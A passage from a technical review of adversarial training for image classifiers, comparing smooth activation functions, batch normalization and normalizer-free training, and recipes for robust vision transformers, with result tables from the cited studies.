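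SmoothReLU has a continuous slope, but at the starting value of α = 400 the slope rises from 0 to 0.8 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, which is almost as abrupt as ReLU. The result shows that non-zero outputs for negative inputs are unnecessary. It is weaker evidence about how gradually the slope must change, because training may have lowered α.

Another test made ELU non-smooth by changing its parameter α. ELU equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope jumps at zero unless α = 1. Accuracy under PGD fell from 41.1% at α = 1 to 33.2% at α = 2, about the same as with ReLU. CELU, a version that stays smooth for every α, lost only 0.5 points over the same change.

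A smoother network could also make the evaluation attack stronger, so gradient masking probably does not explain the gains. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% with 5 attack steps to 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, which suggests the attack had converged. However, no attack in these ImageNet tests was as varied as AutoAttack.

### Smoothness and network size

Xie and colleagues trained larger networks with both activations, which lets readers separate the effect of size from that of smoothness. ResNeXt is a residual network with grouped convolutions.

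| Network | ReLU, PGD (%) | SiLU, PGD (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 42.3 | 9.3 |
| ResNeXt-50, wider | 36.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, 380-pixel images | 36.9 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 39.4 | 46.0 | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt-152, wider, 380-pixel images | 46.3 | 51.2 | 4.9 |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU helped every network, but it helped less when the ReLU version was already more robust. For the small networks, changing the activation was much more efficient than adding layers, since ResNet-50 with SiLU was more robust than ResNet-152 with ReLU.

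The best result came from EfficientNet-L1, the largest of the EfficientNets trained, a family of networks whose proportions came from an automated architecture search. It reached 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% under PGD, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the previous best, a ResNet-152 with softplus. Changes to the training recipe contributed 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points under PGD. All the EfficientNets used SiLU, so it is unclear how much of the rest of the 11.6-point gain under PGD came from the activation and how much from the architecture.

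The gain also depends on the training recipe. The same swap gained 9.3 points in these 100-epoch runs but only 3.5 in the 15-epoch runs of Peng and colleagues. Doubling the training time made the ReLU network less robust, so it may already have been overfitting by epoch 100, which would enlarge SiLU's apparent advantage.

### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

The gains on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on it with a one-step attack, softplus improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU improved it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. The training errors of SiLU and ELU were also 4.1 and 10.6 points higher.

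*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared six activations in WRN-28-10, using a ten-step attack for training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight in ResNet-18. Three papers on the shape of activations also include fixed functions as baselines: *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021), *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026).

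The table gives each function's difference from ReLU in accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Each row uses one attack, but the attacks differ between rows. A dash means the study gives no result for that function.

| Study and setting | Softplus | GELU | SiLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 500,000 extra images | −0.6 | +1.0 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
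| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | +0.7 | −1.4 | – | −1.5 |
| Singla and colleagues, ResNet-18, early stopping | – | −0.9 | −1.7 | – |
| Dai and colleagues, WRN-28-10, 6 million generated images | −10.1 | – | −4.2 | – |
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | – | +0.3 | −3.3 | −8.3 |

No smooth activation function beats ReLU in every setting where the two were compared. SiLU beats ReLU by 1.1 points in one WRN-28-10 comparison with extra data and trails it by 4.2 in another, so the training recipe alone can reverse the result. Some of the smaller differences are noise. Gowal and colleagues found a spread of ±0.23 points when they trained the ReLU baseline ten times without extra data.

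Gowal et al. (2020) concluded that SiLU performs best but that ReLU "remains a good choice". In a WRN-28-10 trained without extra data, SiLU added 0.6 points of robust accuracy, compared with 1.1 for TRADES and about 1.5 for averaging the weights over training. Their record-setting WRN-70-16 combined all three and reached 57.2% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.9% with it, so most of its advantage did not come from the activation function.

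Part of the disagreement probably comes from weight decay. Pang and colleagues had to cut it to a tenth of the usual value for ELU and three other functions, which otherwise did much worse. Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore compared activations at suitable weight decay settings and found that smooth functions, SiLU in particular, meaningfully improved on ReLU only under advanced adversarial training.

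This sensitivity may arise because rescaling changes the shape of SiLU but not ReLU. Multiplying the input by a positive constant c and dividing the output by c leaves ReLU unchanged. The same rescaling turns SiLU into SiLU(cx)/c = x · s(cx), where s is the sigmoid, and multiplies its curvature at zero by c. Batch normalization usually includes a learned scale for each channel, so training can change how sharply SiLU bends. Weight decay that shrinks this scale makes SiLU closer to a straight line but does not affect ReLU's shape.

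### Curvature and robust overfitting

Singla and colleagues argue that curvature, rather than smoothness, is the property to look at. They define the curvature of a smooth activation as its largest second derivative, and relate it to how sharply the network's output bends as the input changes.

For a two-layer network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(w₁x), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

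∇²f(x) = w₁ᵀ · diag(σ″(w₁x) ⊙ w₂) · w₁

so it scales with σ″. Let ν be its largest eigenvalue, g the gradient of f at x, and c the amount by which f must change to flip the decision. If f is locally quadratic, an earlier result gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that flips it:

‖δ‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the bound is close to 1 for a nearly flat function, 0.73 at ν = 1 and 0.5 at ν = 4. Greater curvature helps the attacker because the output can change faster as the perturbation grows. Singla and colleagues present this as intuition rather than proof, because it holds the gradient and the margin fixed, and changing the activation would normally alter both. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the largest eigenvalue was higher for activations with more curvature.

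The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with 10-step PGD and tested with 20-step PGD. The "best" column gives the test accuracy of the weights selected by early stopping. LiSHT is x · tanh(x), a smooth function that looks like the absolute value of x.

| Dataset | Activation | Final, training images (%) | Final, test images (%) | Best, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
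| CIFAR-10 | LiSHT | 92.3 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | GELU | 65.5 | 49.3 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiSHT | 93.6 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.9 | 18.8 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | GELU | 58.0 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.8 | 24.3 | 25.8 |

Late in training, ReLU's robust accuracy fell 1.8 points from its peak on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100, while SiLU's fell 0.5 and 1.5. The smaller drop did not make SiLU more robust than ReLU on CIFAR-10, where it mainly fitted the training images less well and had a lower peak. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished training 5.5 points ahead of ReLU, but it had no lead with early stopping.

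An activation function doesn't have to be smooth to reduce overfitting. LeakyReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a constant k for negative ones, so it has a kink at zero unless k = 1. Singla and colleagues use the jump in slope, 1 − k, as its approximate curvature. With k = 0.5, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 4.0 points, compared with 33.0 for ReLU (k = 0). Its test accuracy under attack was 48.7%, slightly below ReLU's 49.5%. LiSHT's slope changes by about 2 between large negative and large positive inputs, twice as much as ReLU's, which may be why LiSHT overfits more even though its second derivative is finite.

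They also trained networks with the activation x · s(βx), which is SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. (This β is unrelated to the TRADES weight.) Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but test accuracy at the end of training also rose, from 45.2% to 50.6%, so the better fit outweighed the added overfitting. With early stopping, β = 10 was 0.3 points more robust than ReLU and 1.2 points more accurate on clean images.

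The advantage of SiLU over ReLU also depends on network width. Without early stopping, a WRN-28 with SiLU and widening factor 4 matched a ReLU version with widening factor 15. The advantage disappeared at large widths, where Singla and colleagues suggest that low-curvature activations may not be useful.

Smooth activations may help by improving gradients or by regularizing the network, and these two explanations predict opposite effects on training loss. Better gradients should lower it, as they did on ImageNet, where even large networks underfit adversarial images, whereas regularization should raise it, as SiLU did on CIFAR-10. A smooth activation can therefore help for different reasons on the two datasets, so a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

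### Learnable activations

Dai and colleagues let adversarial training learn the activation function's shape instead of choosing it in advance. To see which parts of the shape mattered, they trained networks on clean images with six adjustable activations and tested them with a weak attack, since a strong one would have broken them all. Robustness increased when the activation gave positive outputs for negative inputs. It also increased with curvature up to a point and then fell. Changing the shape for positive inputs had no consistent effect.

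They combined the two useful properties in the Parametric Shifted SiLU:

PSSiLU(x) = x · (s(αx) − β)/(1 − β)

Here α controls the curvature near zero, and β controls the output for negative inputs. At β = 0.3, for example, the slope is close to −0.43 for very negative inputs, so the output there is positive. All layers share α and β, so the network has two extra parameters, which it learns along with the weights.

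They trained WRN-28-10 with PGD on CIFAR-10 plus 6 million images from a diffusion model:

| Activation | Learned parameters | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0 | 49.1 |
| SiLU | 0 | 55.1 |
| ReLU | 0 | 59.3 |
| SiLU with learned α | 1 | 60.4 |
| Softplus with learned α | 1 | 60.9 |
| PSSiLU | 2 | 62.0 |

PSSiLU gained 2.7 points over ReLU here and 4.5 in ResNet-18. Learning α raised softplus by 11.8 points, too large a gain to come from the capacity that one extra parameter adds. By the rescaling argument above, a network with learned scales can already reproduce the effect of any α, so the parameter mostly makes a good curvature easier to reach in training. β, however, gives the function a shape that rescaling cannot produce.

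Dai and colleagues' positive outputs for negative inputs conflict with the LeakyReLU results. Changing k, the slope for negative inputs, from 0 to −0.2 makes those outputs positive, and it lowered final test accuracy from 49.5% to 48.2% and increased overfitting. Dai and colleagues had 6 million extra images, and extra data reduces robust overfitting, so a more flexible activation probably did less harm in their experiments.

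### Tuning curvature directly

Yu and colleagues returned to fixed activations but tuned the curvature as a hyperparameter. They used a family of functions from *RCR-AF* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The family includes parametric softplus, x · s(αx), and a more complicated function built in the same way. The largest second derivatives of these three functions are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively.

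They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three forms and every whole-number α from 1 to 50. The same α gave very different robustness in different forms. When they plotted AutoAttack accuracy against the largest second derivative instead of α, the curves almost coincided below 15 and peaked between 4 and 10. They found a peak in the same range with other training losses, with WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100. Singla and colleagues' best x · s(βx) network, with β = 10, has a largest second derivative of 5, also in this range.

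With a curvature of 7, x · s(αx) reached 54.8% robust accuracy and 87.2% clean accuracy. ReLU reached 51.4% and 85.2%, and GELU, the most robust of the standard functions, reached 51.7% and 84.9%. The comparison favours the tuned function, because each setting was run only once and the standard functions were not tuned equivalently. Among the standard functions, higher curvature also did not consistently mean higher robustness. ELU has a maximum second derivative of 1, compared with 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, but ELU was the least robust, at 43.1%.

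Their explanation concerns how sharply the loss bends when the weights change, whereas Singla and colleagues looked at changes in the input. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared loss, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden weight is

(a · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · a · σ″(z) · x²

where x is the input that the weight multiplies, z the hidden unit's total input, a the unit's output weight, f the prediction and y the target. A larger σ″ can make the loss sharper, and other research links sharp minima to worse results on new data. When Yu and colleagues measured the sharpness, it was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10.

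The formula explains why sharpness might rise above that range, but not why sharpness also rose below it. These measurements also come from networks trained on clean images, so they are only indirect evidence that sharpness causes the loss of robustness.

The curvature range of 4 to 10 does not hold in the ImageNet results of Xie and colleagues. SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, was 3.6 points more robust than parametric softplus with a curvature of 2.5, the reverse of the CIFAR trend. Yu and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and a developer moving to a new dataset or recipe would have to tune the curvature again.

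## Batch normalization and its replacements

Batch normalization speeds up the training of convolutional networks and usually raises clean accuracy. Researchers have also argued that it makes ordinarily trained networks easier to attack, and that it disrupts adversarial training when clean and perturbed images pass through the same layer.

### Batch statistics and running statistics

Let h₁ to h_B be the values of one channel for the B images in a batch. (A convolutional layer also averages over all positions in each image.) Batch normalization computes their mean and variance,

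μ = (1/B) · Σ hᵢ and σ² = (1/B) · Σ (hᵢ − μ)²

and then outputs

a · (hᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + c) + b

The small constant c prevents division by zero. The scale a and the shift b are learned, with one pair for each channel.

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch and are called batch statistics. A deployed network may have to classify a single image, so at test time the layer uses running statistics, which are averages of μ and σ² collected during training.

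An attack can run the network in evaluation mode or training mode. In evaluation mode, the network normalizes with fixed running statistics, so each image's output depends on that image alone. Test-time attacks also target the network in this mode. In training mode, every forward pass recomputes μ and σ² from the current perturbed images, so the statistics change with every attack step, and perturbing one image changes the outputs for all the others in the batch.

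Suppose a unit has the value 5, and ignore a, b and c. With a running mean of 1 and a running variance of 4, evaluation mode turns it into (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If the unit's values over the perturbed images in the batch have a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, training mode turns it into (5 − 2)/3 = 1.

In ordinary training, the batch statistics and the running statistics usually agree by the end. Xie and Yuille found that in adversarial training the means agreed but the variances of some channels did not. Using the running statistics for the last ten training epochs raised the accuracy of their 152-layer ImageNet network under attack from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra compute.

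### Vulnerability after ordinary training

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalization on clean images only, then attacked them with 20-step PGD. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

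| Dataset and network | Clean, without (%) | Clean, with (%) | PGD, without (%) | PGD, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 27.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 32.8 | 22.0 |

The "without" version of WRN-28-10 still has one normalization layer before the classifier. It relies on Fixup, which sets the initial weights so that a residual network can train with almost no normalization.

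Galloway and colleagues used small perturbation budgets. They set ε to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, but their pixel values ran from −2 to 2, so this is about 1.9/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. On ImageNet the budget was about 0.6/255. All the networks in the table are therefore very easy to attack by the standards of adversarial training.

Batch normalization tolerates higher learning rates, so equal rates might have put the normalized networks at a disadvantage. Galloway and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving those networks ten times the initial rate and training all networks for longer. VGG-13 still reached only 28.5% accuracy under attack with normalization, against 40.3% without it.

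Weight decay affected robustness about as much as batch normalization did in a small fully connected network trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels. Under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the network trained without weight decay had 53.2% accuracy, or 8.6% with a single batch normalization layer added. With weight decay, accuracy was 87.9% without normalization and 66.2% with it, so the normalized network with weight decay was more robust than the plain one without it.

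Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern and extended it to other normalization layers, which compute their statistics within a single image:

- **Layer normalization** uses all the channels of the image together.
- **Instance normalization** treats each channel separately.
- **Group normalization** splits the channels into groups and treats each group separately.

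These layers work the same way in training and at test time. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, and both are again measured after ordinary training.

| Normalization | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 34.0 | 92.2 / 29.2 | 71.6 / 28.0 |
| Batch | 93.7 / 28.6 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 76.5 / 19.5 |
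| Instance | 90.7 / 13.4 | 93.4 / 10.8 | 68.0 / 13.7 |
| Layer | 92.5 / 28.9 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 71.1 / 17.4 |
| Group | 92.8 / 26.7 | 92.6 / 6.4 | 74.7 / 20.3 |

Every kind of normalization lowered robustness, so the effect does not depend on averaging over a batch.

### Fragile features and other explanations

Benz and colleagues conjecture that the loss occurs because batch normalization makes a network rely more on features that are useful but not robust. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation. For example, a faint texture may reliably predict "cat" on clean images, but an attacker can erase it with a tiny change.

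They tested the conjecture on altered datasets. In one, only fragile features carried information about the label. ResNet-18 never did better than chance without batch normalization, while the normalized version began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another, the robust features of each image pointed to one class and its fragile features to a different one. The normalized network first followed the robust features, with agreement peaking around 80%, and then switched to the fragile ones. The network without normalization followed the robust features throughout.

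This is good evidence that normalization helps a network learn fragile features when nothing discourages it from doing so, but it does not explain why. Benz and colleagues tested whether anything that stabilizes training has the same effect, and found that adding shortcuts to a 20-layer network barely changed its reliance on fragile features.

*Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* attributes the loss of robustness to the running statistics instead. Adversarial images shift the distributions inside the network, so statistics collected in training no longer fit them at test time. This shift does occur, but layer and group normalization, which keep no running statistics, lowered robustness about as much as batch normalization in tests by Benz and colleagues. The mismatch can therefore be only part of the cause.

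More recently, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that a batch-normalized network can have a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix stretches its input and the activations are linear. In that case, bounding each layer's weights, as many Lipschitz arguments do, gives no useful bound on the whole network.

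A batch of two images and two channels illustrates the mechanism. As in the proof, the mean is not subtracted. The first image has the value 1 in both channels, and the second has 0 and ε. Each layer rotates the pair of channels by the angle whose tangent is 1/2, then divides each channel by its length over the batch. One of the new channels is a weighted difference of two nearly equal old ones, so it is small, and normalization scales it back up along with the ε. While the gap between the second image's two values remains small, it grows by a factor of 5/3 per layer, or about 165 over ten layers. If ε is exactly 0, the gap stays at 0 at any depth.

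The theorem covers the worst case, with weights chosen to produce the growth. When Soleymani and colleagues randomly perturbed inputs to the same kind of network, the ratio of output change to input change stayed nearly constant as depth increased. They also added noise to CIFAR-10 images for an ordinarily trained ResNet-56. Noise that added new directions to an image's matrix of pixel values hurt accuracy much more than noise of equal energy that only changed the strength of existing directions. They present this as support for the theory, but the link is loose because each row of the theorem's matrix is a different image in the batch, while the experiment's matrix is a single image. None of the networks was adversarially trained.

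### The effect under adversarial training

If normalization hurts by encouraging fragile features, adversarial training should remove most of the harm, since a fragile feature is useless on images perturbed to destroy it. Consistent with this, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization had no influence on robust accuracy when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only adversarial images.

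In *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) found that batch normalization improved both clean and robust accuracy. They trained a plain convolutional network with PGD on CIFAR-10, with a training budget 10% larger than the test budget. At a test budget of 8/255, batch normalization raised clean accuracy from 65.1% to 75.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 34.5% to 39.4%. At 16/255, the gains were 15.3 and 5.6 points. On MNIST with a training budget of 0.4, the network failed to train without batch normalization, but with it reached 94.1% AutoAttack accuracy at a test budget of 0.3.

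They attribute the gains to easier optimization. The normalized network had smaller gradients and a loss that curved less sharply as the weights changed, and the distribution of its deepest features varied less from batch to batch. Adversarial training is less stable at large budgets, which is consistent with the larger gains there. Benz and colleagues might have seen no effect because their residual network already trained stably. But the plain network was weak by today's standards, so its large gains may not carry over to a wide residual network.

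The vulnerability that Galloway and colleagues measured is thus well supported for networks trained on clean images, but the evidence does not extend to networks trained only on adversarial images.

### Mixing clean and adversarial images

Many training recipes use both clean and adversarial images because the clean ones help clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille found that this mixture can greatly reduce robustness in networks with batch normalization. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet at 16/255, in the setting of their depth experiments, with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 20.9%, compared with 39.2% for the network trained only on adversarial images. Robustness improved as they removed the clean images a fifth at a time.

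In "Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale" (2020), Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that a single mean and variance describes neither. To test this, they used separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images while sharing all the convolutions. They also trained a version with group normalization, which never combines statistics from different images.

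| Training images | Normalization | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Both | Batch | – | 20.9 |
| Both | Separate batch layers, adversarial set used at test time | 64.4 | 38.3 |
| Both | Separate batch layers, clean set used at test time | 79.3 | – |
| Both | Group | 67.5 | 39.0 |

Both changes restored the robustness. The running means and variances of the two sets also differed markedly, and were larger for adversarial images.

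With separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, a single network contains a good clean classifier and a good robust one, but nobody can tell at test time whether an incoming image has been attacked. A developer who wants robustness therefore has to use the adversarial layers for every image, which gives 64.4% clean accuracy instead of 79.3%. Group normalization doesn't require this choice, and it gave the best clean accuracy of the robust versions.

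Sridhar and colleagues checked the effect on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18, also at 16/255:

| Training loss | Clean, without (%) | Clean, with (%) | AutoAttack, without (%) | AutoAttack, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 55.8 | 66.4 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 67.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Clean and adversarial cross-entropy, equal weight | 81.1 | 51.3 | 16.5 | 12.5 |

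Batch normalization helped when all the training images were adversarial and made no difference to robustness under TRADES. With the mixed loss, it lowered clean accuracy by 30 points and robustness by a smaller amount. Fragile features would not easily explain why clean accuracy fell more.

The effect of mixing clean and adversarial images in training depends on the perturbation budget. Xie and Yuille report that at 8/255 a network with ordinary batch normalization stayed robust on ImageNet even when trained on both, and they cite similar results on small datasets. They suggest that a smaller perturbation leaves clean and adversarial images closer together. The severe failure may therefore not arise at the usual ImageNet budget. The record CIFAR-10 networks of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with TRADES at 8/255, are wide residual networks, a design built around batch normalization.

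### Separate statistics or separate scales

When a network uses two normalization layers, each has its own μ and σ² and its own learned scale a and shift b. Xie and Yuille attributed the benefit to the separate statistics. *Towards Understanding Dual BN in Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) tested the two effects separately and found that separate scales and shifts matter more than separate statistics. It also found that the gap between clean and adversarial images inside the network is not very large, even though the perturbations change many predictions.

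The same paper therefore proposes an explanation based on two tasks instead of two domains. Clean accuracy and robustness place different requirements on the same filters, and a separate a and b for each task let the network weight its channels differently. On this account, normalization is just a convenient place to put a few task-specific parameters, so adapters, which are small add-on modules with their own parameters, should work too. The paper extends its account to them.

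The group normalization result is hard to explain with the two-task account. That network used one set of scales and shifts for clean and adversarial images, yet its robustness was within 0.2 points of the network trained on adversarial images alone. Avoiding mixed statistics was therefore enough to preserve robustness at 16/255 on ImageNet. Mixed statistics may do most of the harm when perturbations are large, while competing tasks may matter more when they are small.

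In another experiment, Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalization on clean images for a few epochs, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead kept the filters from ordinary training and retrained the normalization on adversarial images, accuracy under attack was 0%. Adjusting the normalization's scales and statistics was enough to adapt robust filters to clean images, but it did not make up for the fragile features learned in ordinary training.

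In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar (2025) train only some of a network's layers adversarially and vary how they optimize the normalization layers. Normalization layers typically hold less than 0.2% of the trainable parameters, so capacity could not explain a large effect.

### Replacing or removing individual layers

Peng and colleagues changed only the normalization in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the same short one-step adversarial training as in all their component tests. With instance normalization, training was very hard to converge and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 8.5%, compared with 30.4% for batch normalization. Benz and colleagues also found that instance normalization was usually the least robust kind under ordinary training. They suspect that it discards information about style, such as colour, which an attacker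 can change only with a large perturbation. The result from Peng and colleagues is weak evidence for this explanation because their network barely converged.

They also removed one of the three batch normalization layers in each block:

| Layer removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| First | 56.2 | 31.6 |
| Second | 56.0 | 31.3 |
| Third | 54.2 | 29.6 |

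When Peng and colleagues removed the first layer from their nearly finished network, accuracy under PGD rose from 39.5% to 39.9%. Removing two layers brought no further gain. A 0.4-point gain is too small to support a design rule without repeated runs.

### Training without any normalization

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Haotao Wang, Aston Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces NoFrost (normalizer-free robust training), which removes every batch normalization layer. This avoids mixed statistics because no layer computes statistics of the images. NoFrost also needs no second set of layers, so there is no need to choose between sets at test time.

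Deep networks without normalization are hard to train, because the size and mean of the activations drift from layer to layer. NoFrost builds on earlier normalizer-free networks, which control the drift through the weights:

1. Take out the batch normalization layers.
2. Before each forward pass, standardize the weights of every unit. If unit i has N incoming weights Wᵢⱼ with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the network uses γ · (Wᵢⱼ − μᵢ)/(σᵢ · √N), where γ is a fixed number. This technique is called scaled weight standardization.
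3. Compute gradients through this formula, so that the constraint holds throughout training.
4. Clip any gradient that is too large relative to the weights it would update. Earlier work introduced this step to make large batches and strong data augmentation possible.

The formula reproduces much of the effect of batch normalization without using statistics of the data. The standardized weights of a unit sum to zero, so a constant offset shared by all its inputs cancels. ReLU outputs are never negative and would otherwise pass on such an offset. The squares of the weights sum to γ², so N independent inputs with variance 1 give an output with variance γ², whatever the layer's width.

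On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with NoFrost reached 74.06% clean accuracy, 2.00 points below the same network after ordinary training. Peng and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50, trained only on adversarial images at 4/255, reached 63.9%, about 12 points below ordinary training.

Part of that difference comes from having clean images in the training loss. Adding them also raised the clean accuracy of Xie and Yuille's group-normalized network by 5.2 points over adversarial-only training, with almost the same robustness. High clean accuracy alone does not make a method better, since lowering the TRADES weight β can raise clean accuracy while reducing robustness. NoFrost also changes how the network represents its weights, so comparing it with a batch-normalized network does not isolate the effect of removing mixed statistics.

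### Normalization in current robust networks

Despite these results, batch normalization remains the standard choice in the strongest convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks of Peng and colleagues keep two batch normalization layers in every block. The large vision transformers that now lead on ImageNet use layer normalization, but they inherited it with the rest of the standard transformer architecture, and they also differ from the convolutional networks in their data and training recipe.

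The tests that change only the normalization are mostly small or old. Sridhar and colleagues used small networks, Xie and Yuille used a perturbation budget of 16/255, and Peng and colleagues used a 15-epoch recipe with a one-step attack. None replaced layer normalization with batch normalization in an adversarially trained transformer, so the transformers' lead is not evidence that layer normalization helps.

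## Adversarial training of vision transformers

Vision transformers usually come with their own training recipe, and that recipe works badly once the training images carry adversarial perturbations. It exists because a convolution builds in two assumptions: neighbouring pixels belong together, and a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. A transformer has to learn both from data. Developers make up for this in ordinary training with heavy data augmentation:

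- MixUp blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.
- RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotation or a shift in brightness.
- Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle.

The recipe also uses AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, with a weight decay of 0.05.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, applied this recipe to adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. Their main network, XCiT-S12, has 26 million parameters. It reaches 82.0% clean accuracy after ordinary training, compared with 76.0% for ResNet-50. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy was only 28.7%, below the 35.5% that a ResNet-50 with GELU had reached.

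The usual training recipe for convolutional networks also fails. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained ViT-B, a standard large transformer, on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and ten-step PGD. Without gradient clipping, the gradient exploded at the start of training and the network finished at 10% accuracy, no better than chance.

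### The light recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues searched for a better recipe on 100 classes of ImageNet, using a 3-million-parameter version of XCiT and a one-step training attack. They measured robustness with the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

The first technique tried was an ε warm-up, which increases the perturbation budget linearly to its full size over the first epochs. A 20-epoch warm-up raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9% and clean accuracy from 48.5% to 56.1%. A 30-epoch warm-up did no better.

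Next they trained with all 16 combinations of the four augmentations. Every run also used random crops, flips and colour changes. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Added augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 56.6 | 35.4 |
| RandAugment | 65.3 | 37.6 |
| MixUp and CutMix | 62.0 | 38.2 |
| MixUp | 61.0 | 38.6 |
| None | 66.8 | 39.2 |
| Random Erasing | 67.3 | 39.2 |

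Finally, they tried seven weight decay values. The highest robust accuracy, 42.0%, came from a value of 0.5, which is ten times the usual one. The others gave between 38.7% and 40.9%.

They then added the three changes one after another on the full ImageNet, with XCiT-S12 and the whole of AutoAttack:

| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.7 | 28.7 |
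| + ε warm-up over 10 epochs | 72.0 | 29.4 |
| + basic augmentation only | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.3 | 41.8 |

Dropping the heavy augmentation accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points. The warm-up, which had gained more than 4 points on the subset, added only 0.7 here. Larger versions of the network reached 45.2% and 47.6%.

Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains. After the two gradient attacks in AutoAttack, FAB fooled the model on one more image and Square Attack on none. Robust accuracy also fell steadily to about zero as the perturbation budget at test time grew.

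The recipe also helped other networks. In the table, DeiT-S is a standard vision transformer, PoolFormer replaces attention with averaging over neighbouring patches, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The last two columns show clean accuracy after ordinary training.

| Network | AutoAttack, heavy recipe (%) | AutoAttack, light recipe (%) | Ordinary training, heavy (%) | Ordinary training, light (%) |
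|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| DeiT-S | 32.7 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
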